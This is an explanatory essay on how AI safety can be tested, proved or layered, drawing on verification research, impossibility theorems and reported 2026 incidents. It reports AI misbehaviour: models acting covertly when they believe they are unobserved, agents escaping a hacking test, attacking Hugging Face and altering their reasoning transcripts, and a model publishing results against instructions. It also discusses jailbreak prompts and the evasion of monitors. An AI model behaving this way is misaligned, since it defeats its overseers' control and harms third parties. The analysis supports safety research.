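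The team also revisited the insecure code that users had requested for teaching. GPT-4.1 trained on this code seemed normal, but when a question mentioned preparing a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. So the earlier finding that a good reason for requesting the code prevents misalignment was only partly right, at least for this model.

Dubiński and colleagues describe their experiments as small and artificial. They still think such repairs can be worthwhile, because the repairs often reduce the triggered failures too. Because the researchers had planted the fault themselves, they also knew which cues to try, an advantage a company might lack.

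### Thirty times fewer covert actions

OpenAI, working with Apollo Research, reported a thirtyfold fall in covert actions after training. The trained models also recognised tests more often, which makes the fall harder to interpret.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model acts covertly in 12% of runs when it doesn't realise it is being tested, and never when it does. At first it recognises no tests. If training did nothing except teach it to recognise 29 tests out of 30, the measured rate would fall thirtyfold, from 12% to 0.4%, yet the model would behave exactly as before in real use. This is the extreme case, and the actual training probably did change the models' behaviour. But a developer can't tell from the reduction alone how much of it came from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test.

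### What 0.4% means in a million runs

A remaining failure rate of 0.4% means about 4,000 failures in a million comparable runs. A test of 100 runs would produce no failures about two times out of three. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.4% would take about 750 runs without a failure.

These figures apply only to runs like those in the test. Testers who study covert action put models under pressure because ordinary requests might produce nothing to measure. Suppose half of the test runs order an agent to hide a mistake, and in the other half the agent discovers its own mistake late in a job. In a million real uses, the first situation arises ten times and the second 990 times. The failure rates below are invented.

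| | Ordered to hide a mistake | Finds its own mistake | Average in the test | Failures in a million real uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | 20% | 4% | 12% | 42 |
| After the patch | 0% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 8 |

Applying the test's 0.4% failure rate to every real use would predict 4,000 failures after the patch instead of eight. The improvement is also thirtyfold in the test but only about fivefold in real use, because the patch worked best in the situation that rarely arises there. With other numbers, the test could instead underestimate the failures or the improvement.

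The 0.41% that Dubiński and colleagues measured has the same limitation. Many people ask models for code, but few ask how to make a quick buck and want the answer written as a Python program. To forecast from this result, a developer would need to know how often real prompts combine a cue from the bad training with a question that the model might answer badly.

### Removing a fault or making it rarer

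A language model gives almost every possible text some probability, so training can't make a failure impossible. It is more useful to compare the patched model with a similar model that never had the fault. If the two fail equally often, even in the situations that used to cause failures, the fault is gone for practical purposes. The repaired GPT-4o met this standard on plain questions but not when given the Python instruction.

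An instruction or a filter may prevent nearly all of the failures, but it can't remove the fault from the model. Training can, and is most likely to succeed when the failures share a cause and the training changes that cause. The experiments in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a small part of the model's internal activity that carried the broad misbehaviour, and blocked it throughout the bad training. The rate of misaligned answers was then 0.0%, compared with 27.7% without the block. Editing the weights after the bad training left the disposition in place. OpenAI likewise restored the earlier GPT-4o instead of training the flattery out of the new one. Either approach is possible only if the developer knows the cause or still has an unaffected version, and a model that scores 0.0% on one set of questions might still misbehave when given other cues.

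Training is more likely to leave the fault in place when its examples differ from the original failures in some way the model can detect. The model can then learn to behave well in the new setting without changing what it does in the old one. If the pharmacy's training examples all come from its website, the assistant might learn to ask for a missing unit there and still guess when the same question comes by text. The pharmacy should therefore repeat its tests with new questions in the settings where the failures first occurred, and also test in settings the training left out.

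A small amount of further training can bring harmful behaviour back. Qi and colleagues trained the safe version of Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, and after only six small adjustments to its weights, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. Its safety training had evidently left the ability to give such answers intact and easy to bring out. Qi and colleagues also cite findings that further training on harmless data can weaken a model's safety, so a developer has to recheck old patches after each later round of training, even one unrelated to safety.

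## What a guarantee would have to prove

A guarantee is a claim, proved from stated assumptions, about every case in a defined class, including cases nobody has tested. Like a test result, it applies to only one version of a model.

### The three parts of a guarantee

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose building AI systems that come with safety guarantees. Each guarantee needs three parts. A safety specification describes mathematically what must not happen. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A verifier provides either a proof that the system meets the specification or an upper bound on the probability of a violation, assuming the world model is right.

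A guarantee needs a world model because most harm happens outside the computer. Without that model, a verifier can only relate a program's outputs to its inputs. It could prove, for example, that the program never prints a number above 500, but whether a child is harmed depends on what people do with the number.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10. Informal testing is level 1, a standard set of tests is level 2, and an automatic tool that keeps changing its inputs to make the system fail is level 4. They think strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the verifier also calculates how much of the range of possible situations it has not yet covered. A level 9 verifier gives an upper limit that the true probability of failure cannot exceed, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to check.

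A guarantee can rule out a failure, as long as its assumptions hold. A high test score describes only the cases tested. A statistical bound such as the 3/n rule extends the result to other cases drawn from the same mix, but it can't rule out a failure. A company's promise that its assistant is safe adds no evidence.

### A dispenser with a daily limit

Suppose the pharmacy sells a locked dispenser for children's paracetamol. A pharmacist enters the child's weight, w kilograms, and a parent presses a button to ask for a dose of 15w milligrams. The program adds up everything it has released in the past 24 hours and refuses the new dose if it would take the total above 60w milligrams. The specification is that the dispenser never releases more than 60w milligrams in any 24 hours.

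The proof takes a few lines. The total starts at zero, which is within the limit. It can rise only when the program releases a dose, and the program releases one only if the new total will be within the limit. At all other times the total stays the same or falls, as old doses pass out of the 24-hour window. So no sequence of button presses can take the total above 60w.

There are too many cases to establish this by testing each one. If a parent may or may not press the button in each minute of a day, there are about 10^433 possible sequences. The proof covers all of them, so it does not depend on any theory of how parents behave.

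The proof assumes that the clock is right, that the pump releases the amount the program asks for, and that w is the child's weight in kilograms. Engineers can allow for some errors. If the pump may release up to 5% too much, the same argument proves a limit of 63w. But if the pharmacist enters 30 for a child who weighs 30 pounds, the dispenser will release up to 1,800 mg a day when the limit should be 816 mg. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about w is false. The proof also doesn't account for paracetamol in any cold remedy the parents give the child, because the specification covers only what the dispenser releases.

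Engineers have proved properties of much larger programs. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a research programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), gives the example of the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system. seL4 withstood sustained attempts by specialists to break into real systems that used it, including a crewed helicopter.

### "Never help cause serious harm"

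Now suppose a developer wants to prove that a general-purpose assistant will never help cause serious harm. The first problem is the specification. The dispenser's limit is stated in milligrams and hours, which the program can measure. But Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague, that people disagree in some cases about whether anyone was harmed, and that whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the world.

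Two people might ask in the same words how much paracetamol is dangerous, one because a toddler has found the bottle and the other because they want to poison someone. Since the two conversations may be identical, no rule based only on the text can allow an answer to the first person and forbid it to the second. The specification would have to refer to what happens afterwards, so the world model would have to cover the intentions and later actions of strangers.

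A developer could use a simpler substitute, such as forbidding any answer that contains instructions on a given list. A program can enforce that rule, and someone could prove that it does. But the list would omit harmful instructions nobody had thought of, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a system optimising for such a substitute may find loopholes in it.

They also consider requiring the assistant never to give advice it believes to be harmful. The verifier would then not have to predict the advice's consequences, but would need a reliable way to read a network's beliefs from its internal activity. The assistant could also give harmful advice that it sincerely believes is safe, for example because it mistook 30 pounds for 30 kilograms.

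The specification could be learned from human judgements, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that several different sets of preferences can usually explain the same data, even if the data are unlimited. A proof that a system satisfies the wrong set would be of little use.

They suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead of each part. For a self-driving car, it is easier to define a collision than correct recognition of every object on the road. It is also easier to require that a DNA synthesiser never make listed pathogens than to require that a chatbot never help anyone who wants to make one. A guarantee about the synthesiser could prevent some of the worst consequences of a harmful conversation, but it would prove nothing about the conversation itself.

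### Proofs and the physical world

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats are unlikely in the near term. Formal verification means proving that a program or a mathematical model has some property, but such a proof does not automatically apply to physical objects.

Dickson's example is the landing of the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a tool called PropCheck to verify that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs. They did not prove that the lander would reach the ground safely, or even that its computer would not short-circuit. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the total risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

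The world model is even harder to build when the threat involves living things. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require detailed data about its starting state. Misinformation may be even harder to model, because a chatbot's developer cannot know who will repeat an answer or in what context, and even a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context.

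A commenter on Dickson's article objects that it attacks a more ambitious claim than Dalrymple and colleagues need, because proving that a machine cannot make a listed pathogen does not require simulating the human body. The objection is fair for known pathogens, but the machine could still make a dangerous new one, which is the case Dickson has in mind. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proofs about biology are far beyond current science.

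Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If a proof covers 300 steps and the model has at most a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong at each step, the system should meet its specification with a probability of at least 0.9999^300, or about 97%. Instead of predicting what people will do, the model can also allow for everything they might do, as the dispenser's does, and require the specification to hold in every case. But in open conversation, what people might do includes using ordinary chemistry advice to make a weapon, so the only assistant that passed might be one that refused to discuss chemistry.

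They also argue that any AI that can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans must be able to model the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This doesn't seem to follow. A guarantee has to cover every plan, while a dangerous system may need to predict only the people and machines involved in its own plan, and it can try again if it fails.

Their last reply is that every safety method depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This helps because an engineer can check whether the pharmacist entered kilograms, but an explicit assumption may still be false. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. Dickson also compares their proposal with structural engineering, but points out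 that engineers' models estimate how likely a bridge is to fail. Such an estimate would still be valuable for an AI system, as long as nobody mistook it for proof that the system could not fail.

Even a sound proof may describe the wrong system. Dickson notes that someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot tell whether the model answering them is the one the proof covers. Ammann accepts that this is an open problem and suggests adapting existing methods from cryptography and supply-chain security.

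### Proofs about large networks

The size of neural networks is a separate difficulty. Even with a precise specification and a good world model, the developer would have to reason about billions of weights. Ammann says that the effort needed for a proof has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system. A direct mathematical proof that a power grid stays stable under a neural network's control may not be feasible.

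Developers may not need to prove anything about the whole network, however. They could have the network propose plans, then run only those that a separate checker can verify, as the dispenser would do if the pharmacy's assistant pressed the button. They would not need to understand how the network works, as long as it had no other way to act.

Another option is to look for a certificate, a mathematical object that implies the property and is easier to check than to find. Consider a ball rolling in a bowl. Friction can only reduce its total energy, so if it starts with too little energy to reach the rim, it can never get out, whatever path it takes. The certificate is the formula for energy and a proof that energy never rises. For a complicated controller, an AI system can search for a formula that plays the same role. Nobody has to trust that system, because a much simpler program checks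 the result. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a few hundred lines of code are enough to check a formal proof.

This answers part of the objection about size. If the search finds no certificate, the developer has no guarantee, although the controller may still be safe. If AI makes proofs easy to produce, people will have to put more of their effort into checking the specification and the assumptions. Ammann expects this shift, and part of ARIA's programme is meant to help people find hidden assumptions and cases where a specification gives the wrong result.

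### ARIA changes course

ARIA's programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the guaranteed-safe proposal's first author. It set out to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers", which would check its proposals before anyone acted on them.

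In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems to use its tools. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. Ammann, who now directs the programme, says ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for writing and checking proofs. She also says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

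ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the programme's total funding as £59 million and lists eight cybersecurity projects, which share £22 million. The projects will test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware, including code on Android devices and systems for containing AI agents. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

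These projects have much clearer specifications than a general chatbot would. A firewall, for example, handles messages in fixed formats, and engineers can define which ones it must block. If the projects succeed, they could limit the damage an AI agent does after it misbehaves, but they would not guarantee that it behaves well, which was closer to the original ambition.

Dickson predicted that AI would not help much until it was superhuman, by which time it would be too late. But Dickson did expect AI to help find proofs, and mainly doubted that it would help model the physical world. ARIA's shift from physical systems to software is consistent with that distinction, although ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence.

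### What undecidability rules out

Some critics argue that guarantees for general AI are mathematically impossible because certain questions about programs are undecidable. A question is undecidable if no single procedure can answer it correctly for every program.

Suppose a checker could examine any program and determine whether it would ever release an overdose. For any program P, an engineer could write a new program that runs P with the pump disconnected and then, if P finishes, reconnects the pump and releases an overdose. Running the checker on the new program would show whether P finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the checker cannot exist. Rice's theorem extends the result to every property of what programs compute, except properties that all programs have or none do.

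This does not affect the proof about the dispenser, which concerns one program written to be easy to check. A useful verifier can also return "don't know". If it never approves an unsafe program, a developer can reject every program it does not approve. The developer will lose some safe programs this way, and by the theorem, no verifier can avoid all such losses without making other mistakes.

Checking the behavior of a language model with fixed weights and a maximum length for its inputs and outputs is a decidable problem. The model has a finite number of possible inputs, and its calculation for each one always ends, so a computer could in principle work through them all, though in practice there are far too many. An agent that can write and run its own programs with unlimited memory comes closer to the general, undecidable case, but its developer can restrict what it runs.

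Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove a related result in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*. They define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, trust as the assumption that the system is safe, and artificial general intelligence as a system that always matches or exceeds human ability. Under these definitions, no system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. The definition of general intelligence is strict enough to exclude a system that sometimes declines a question a person could answer. Such a system might still be extremely useful, and the result does not rule out its being safe.

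### A theorem about harmful prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an impossibility result that applies more directly to language models. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved:

P = α × P(bad) + (1 − α) × P(good)

The number α is the weight of the bad source before the model receives a prompt. Safety training can make it very small. The theorem assumes that α is above zero and that, on a scale from −1 to +1, sentences from the bad source score below some negative level γ on average. It also assumes that the two sources remain distinguishable however much text has come before. The number β measures this as a lower limit on how much evidence, on average, each further sentence from the bad source provides about which source produced the text.

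Under these assumptions, some prompt can always bring the model's average behaviour arbitrarily close to γ, or below it. For example, suppose α is one in a million and β is 1. Each sentence in the style of the bad source then multiplies the odds in favour of that source by about e, or 2.7. The odds are about even after 14 such sentences and roughly 1,000 to 1 after 21, so the model then continues the text much as the bad source would.

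The calculation also shows that making the bad source rarer may help little. If further training reduces α from one in a million to one in a billion, an attacker needs only about seven more sentences. As long as α isn't zero and the other assumptions hold, no reduction rules out the attack.

Wolf and colleagues extend the result to some common safeguards. With a protective instruction at the start of the conversation, the attacker just needs a longer prompt, provided that no single stretch of text can favour one source too strongly. Under similar assumptions, the attacker can also spread the prompt over several turns. Generating several answers and choosing the best one doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. In experiments with Meta's LLaMA models, prompts built by the method in the proof caused misbehaviour.

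The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the bad source stays bad and distinguishable for as long as the prompt continues. Almost any language model gives harmful text some small probability, so the condition that α is above zero is easy to meet. But a model could learn to refuse when a prompt is full of abuse, and then more abuse would not necessarily make it behave worse. Researchers have to test experimentally how well the assumption fits each model.

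For models that meet its assumptions, the theorem rules out a guarantee that no prompt of any length will make the model misbehave. It concerns only the model itself, with its weights fixed, so a separate program, such as the dispenser, could still limit what the model can do. The existence of a harmful prompt also doesn't determine how many ordinary users will send one.

### Estimates from inside the network

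Some methods between ordinary testing and proof use a network's internal activity to estimate how often it would fail on inputs nobody has tried. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied small models that always choose the most likely next token, so the only randomness came from the input, which they drew from a precisely defined distribution. They tried to estimate how often an input would make the model choose a particular token, even if this was too rare to see in a random sample.

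They compared importance sampling with activation extrapolation. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare token, then corrects the estimate for having searched, much as Angell and colleagues corrected for using an unsafe copy. Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to the scores the model gives possible next tokens, and calculates how often the rare token would score highest. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both methods were better than plain sampling.

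Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found weaknesses in both approaches for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often produced no suitable input and gave an estimate of zero. The leading extrapolation method splits each recorded pattern of internal activity into two parts and recombines them, turning 1,000 patterns into a million artificial ones. This treats the parts as independent, which they may not be, and it tended to overestimate the probability of rare events.

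Their own method reaches the rare event in stages. To estimate a probability of one in a billion, the program might start with 1,000 patterns of activity and keep the 100 that come closest to producing the token. It copies these to get back to 1,000, then varies the copies slightly while keeping them similar to the activity that ordinary inputs produce. If it keeps a tenth of the patterns in each of nine rounds, the estimate is (1/10)^9, or one in a billion, without a billion trials.

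This procedure would be right on average if it used the true distribution of internal activity. That distribution is unknown, so the program uses a fitted approximation, and any error in the fit carries over to the estimate. When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat the strongest earlier one in one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it in a two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the earlier method could do better because its estimates tended to be too high.

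They also criticise how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. That scoring could not handle an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A developer forecasting an unknown failure would not have those probabilities.

These results are far from a guarantee about a chatbot. The models are tiny, the event is the choice of one token, someone has to define the input distribution precisely, and the methods give estimates rather than proven limits. But Wu and Hilton point out that the methods could also be used in training. Adversarial training corrects a model on harmful inputs that somebody has found, whereas training a model to lower its estimated failure probability might also correct failures that no search has yet triggered.

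### Possible perfection

For a simple enough program, an assessor can ask how likely it is to have no faults at all. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, compare this with estimating a failure rate. If a program is perfect with probability q, and otherwise fails with probability p on each use, the probability that it gets through T uses without a failure is

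q + (1 − q) × (1 − p)^T

The second term shrinks towards zero as T grows, but the first doesn't change. Bertolino and Strigini consider a critical system in a million cars that each make 300 trips a year for ten years, or three billion trips in all. If the system fails once in a billion trips on average, it has only a 5% chance of completing them all without failing. But if an assessor is justifiably 90% confident that the program contains no dangerous fault, the chance that every trip is safe is at least 90%, whether there are three billion trips or three trillion.

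Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, suggest that this is how the certification of aircraft software really works. An aircraft type makes perhaps 1,000 test flights, far too few to support a claim about the tens of millions of flights it may go on to make. But the test flights may justify the first six months of service with a small fleet if there is also strong evidence that the software has no serious faults. Those months then provide evidence for the next six. Rushby and colleagues present this as a theory to test, partly by asking certifiers whether it matches their own judgements.

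Bertolino and Strigini think a claim of perfection can be plausible for a program of a few lines that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, or for one particular kind of failure that a formal proof excludes. Ideally, an assessor would also know how many similar programs had turned out to be free of faults, but Bertolino and Strigini found that nobody was collecting those statistics. Tests remain useful in case such a claim is wrong. The guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket had a defect that was certain to make the mission fail, so a single realistic test could have revealed it.

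Bev Littlewood and John Rushby combined a possibly perfect program with an ordinary one. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains their design, which has two channels. Channel A does the main job and is too complex to be perfect, but tests show that it fails about once in 1,000 demands. Channel B is very simple and only has to bring the system to a safe state if A fails dangerously. The assessor gives B a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. The probability that the whole system fails on a random demand is then at most

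1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Multiplying the failure rates of two ordinary programs would be unjustified, because both might fail on the same difficult inputs. Here the second number is instead the probability that B has any fault. If B is perfect, it works on every input, including those on which A fails, and the calculation pessimistically assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

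One in a million is therefore an average over the assessor's uncertainty about whether B is perfect. There is a 99.9% chance that it is, in which case the system never fails dangerously. There is a 0.1% chance that it isn't, in which case the system may fail as often as A does, once in 1,000 demands. At that rate, a million demands would produce about 1,000 failures.

The result holds only if the system has a safe state and stays safe as long as either channel works. B must reliably detect when A is failing. A's failure rate must come from tests that match real use, with a judge that misses no failures. The assessor's doubts about the two channels must also be independent, which they rarely are, since both teams may have misunderstood the same requirement.

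To allow for shared mistakes, Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C that both channels fail for the same reason. The total becomes

C + (1 − C) × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000

Under British nuclear practice, no one can claim a value of C below one in 100,000. With C at that limit, the total is about 1.1 in 100,000, or eleven times one in a million. Almost all of that total comes from C.

The pharmacy could use its assistant as channel A and the dispenser as channel B. If the assistant asks for too much paracetamol once in 1,000 requests, and the dispenser's program has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a fault, multiplying the two gives one overdose in a million requests. But both rely on the same record of the child's weight. If that record is wrong for one child in 10,000 and leads both to allow an overdose, the rate is about 100 times higher, no matter how good the proof is.

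The pharmacy would have trouble finding a channel B for open conversation. A program simple enough to be perfect can add up milligrams, but it can't recognise every request that might lead to serious harm. The usual substitute is another neural network, which is no more likely to be perfect than the assistant is.

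## Whether layered safeguards and repair can stand in for a guarantee

A developer who can't prove that an assistant is safe can still surround it with several imperfect safeguards, release it gradually and repair whatever goes wrong. How well this works depends on how often the safeguards fail together, and on whether anyone can undo the damage when they do.

### The case for doing without a guarantee

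No complex technology has a full guarantee. Airliners carried passengers before testing could show how rarely their software would fail, and medicines go on sale after trials too small to reveal the rarest side effects. Most people accept both because engineers add backups, regulators collect reports of problems, and manufacturers fix what they find. Requiring AI companies to prove their products safe before release would hold them to a standard that aviation and medicine have never met.

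Using several backups is called defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of nuclear power, which combines reliable plants with surveillance and emergency plans. It also describes the common picture of safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, in which an accident happens only when the holes line up. If safety training leaves a fault in the pharmacy's AI assistant, a filter may still block the overdose, and if the filter misses it, a pharmacist may catch it.

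Developers can also learn about a system by releasing it gradually. In iterative deployment, they give it to a few users, watch what happens, fix the problems and then widen access. In its first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) credited this practice with improving its safety infrastructure. After its long-running model misbehaved in limited internal use, OpenAI wrote that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". It concluded that developers must combine tests with close monitoring, safeguards that can intervene, and the ability to pause or go back to an earlier version. OpenAI hopes to catch the failures that tests miss while they are still small.

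For fairly common failures, this is a strong argument. If OpenAI gave a new model 1% of ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic for a week, the model would receive 175 million messages. A fault that causes one failure in 10 million messages would cause about 17 failures that week. The messages would come from real users, so the developer wouldn't have to imagine what users might ask, although the first users may differ from later ones. But a fault that causes one failure in a billion messages would have only a 16% chance of appearing during that week, and after the full release it would cause two or three failures a day.

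### What a shared cause does to three layers

Suppose an overdose can reach a parent only if three safeguards all miss it, and each misses 1% of overdoses. If their misses are independent, all three miss one overdose in a million:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's misses come from wrong weights in the pharmacy's records, which all three safeguards use. When the weight is wrong, they all miss the overdose together. This is a common-cause failure, the failure of several safeguards at once for the same reason. The share of overdoses that get through is now

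0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)³ ≈ 0.001

About one overdose in 1,000 reaches a parent, a thousand times as many as before. Almost all of these come from the shared cause, so further safeguards that use the same records barely help.

| Safeguards | Overdoses missed if independent | Overdoses missed if a tenth of misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
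| 3 | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |

The pharmacy would do better to weigh the child.

Safeguards can also fail together because some cases are hard for all of them. Suppose 99% of overdoses are obvious and 1% are subtle, and each of three safeguards misses 0.5% of the obvious ones and 50.5% of the subtle ones, with independent misses within each group. Each safeguard still misses 1% of overdoses overall, but about one overdose in 780 gets past all three. Someone who deliberately produced only subtle cases would get 13% of them through.

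Testing the safeguards together is the direct way to measure how often they all fail at once, and the 3/n rule applies to that test too. To show with 95% confidence that all three miss no more than one overdose in a million, the pharmacy would have to run about three million test overdoses and stop every one.

### Alignment methods that fail together

Dung and Mai asked how far this problem affects methods for making AI systems safe. They took seven methods and seven conditions that might make them fail, then used argument, not experiments, to judge which conditions threatened which methods. They call their analysis exploratory and highly uncertain.

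Three of the methods fit easily into the way companies train models today. One trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, another uses an AI system's ratings instead, and in weak-to-strong generalisation a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. Dung and Mai argue that all three could fail under the same five conditions:

- The model's abilities become extreme or increase in a sudden jump.
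- Early in its development, the model learns to pretend that it shares its developers' aims.
- Training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes the model misbehave broadly.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing one.
- The model generalises from its safety training in a dangerous way.

A developer who combined these three methods might have little more protection than one of them provides.

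Other combinations look better. Debate and representation engineering, for example, cover many of each other's weaknesses. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Dung and Mai think this could expose a model that was only pretending to be safe, but it would fail if the systems colluded or the judge couldn't follow the argument. Representation engineering changes the internal activity that a model associates with concepts such as honesty. It needs no judge and gives no opportunity for collusion, but a model that had learned early to pretend might deceive the people using the method. Nobody has shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model.

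Six of the seven methods, including both of these, depend on the model generalising safely from its training. The exception is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies would have a strong incentive not to use it.

The analysis shows which methods could fail together but not how often they would. It also leaves out monitoring and testing, which developers rely on when training fails. A monitor or a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach) works differently from training and should often fail for different reasons. But a model that is good at finding security flaws might both escape the sandbox and alter the records that a monitor reads. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Sam Manning, a researcher at the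 think tank GovAI, as saying that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had tried to cover their tracks and modify their reasoning transcripts.

### What repair needs

Repair works only if someone notices the failure, the damage is survivable and the developer fixes the fault before it does too much more harm. If a fault caused 250 failures a day, and OpenAI took four days to notice it and three more to fix it, it would cause 1,750 failures before the repair. That may be acceptable if each failure only gives someone the wrong closing time for a shop. But if each failure had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing permanent harm, the chance of at least one such harm in that week would be 83%.

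Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, distinguished low-stakes from high-stakes settings in his 2021 essay *Low-stakes alignment*. In a low-stakes setting, a few decisions don't matter much, and people care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. The developer needs a good way to score answers but doesn't have to foresee every situation, because continual retraining can correct mistakes as they appear. In a high-stakes setting, a few bad decisions can do unacceptable harm before retraining has any effect, so the developer must deal with rare failures in advance.

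The same assistant can work in both settings. The pharmacy can learn from complaints about its opening hours, but it can't wait for a fatal overdose before teaching the assistant to handle weights in pounds. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It lists five criteria for risks the company should prepare for in advance, and one is that the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable".

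Repair is also harder once a model has left its developer's control. A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for everyone, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update that flattered users. But if a company publishes a model's weights, anyone who has downloaded them can keep using the old version. A later patch protects only the people who install it, and a little more training may undo it.

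A model's actions can be just as hard to undo. When OpenAI's long-running model disobeyed instructions by publishing its results, the company quickly closed the submission. But other participants in the public benchmark had already seen it, and OpenAI lists six later record-setting entries that cite it. No one was harmed, but closing the submission would have been no more effective if the model had published a password or weapon instructions.

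### Failures that allow no second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody could repair the worst failure. While AI systems are too weak to overpower humanity, people can survive their failures and learn from them. Once a system is strong enough, a single failure could leave no one able to correct it. The developers' methods would have to work on the first such system, despite having been tried only on weaker ones. A stronger system also has options that weaker ones lacked, so their good behaviour may be little evidence of how it will behave. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to that of a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach after launch.

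Christiano answered an earlier version of this argument in 2022. He agreed that developers have to succeed on the first critical attempt but argued that they can learn useful things beforehand. Weaker systems may deceive people or evade controls for the same reasons a dangerous system would, and researchers can study those failures while they are still harmless. Abilities may also grow in small steps, which would let developers test their safeguards on each system before building a slightly stronger one.

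The disagreement is largely about how much the failures of weak systems resemble those of strong ones. OpenAI's long-running model provides some evidence for both sides. Earlier models had given up when they met the same restriction, so tests on them did not reveal what a more persistent model would do. But the new failure appeared in a limited trial, did little damage and led to better tests, which is evidence that developers can learn from a new kind of failure if they survive its first occurrence.

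OpenAI's leaders have since accepted part of the concern. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Altman and Brockman warned that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. Their proposal would require growth in small steps, but only if other developers agreed to it.

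### OpenAI's record in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed two serious failures in the same week. In the first, its long-running model misbehaved. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried* reports that this had apparently happened at least ten weeks before the disclosure. In the second, agents escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and attacked Hugging Face. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both without their usual guardrails.

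Several layers failed or were missing. According to Gioino, OpenAI said that it had intentionally left its safeguards off during the test, and its own report showed that its monitoring had failed to flag what the agents were doing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed over the attack, states that OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. Because the safeguards were off, a calculation based on how they perform in the public product would not have applied to this test.

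In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes stronger isolation, tighter network restrictions and wider monitoring. The company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If staff couldn't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity. The monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered.

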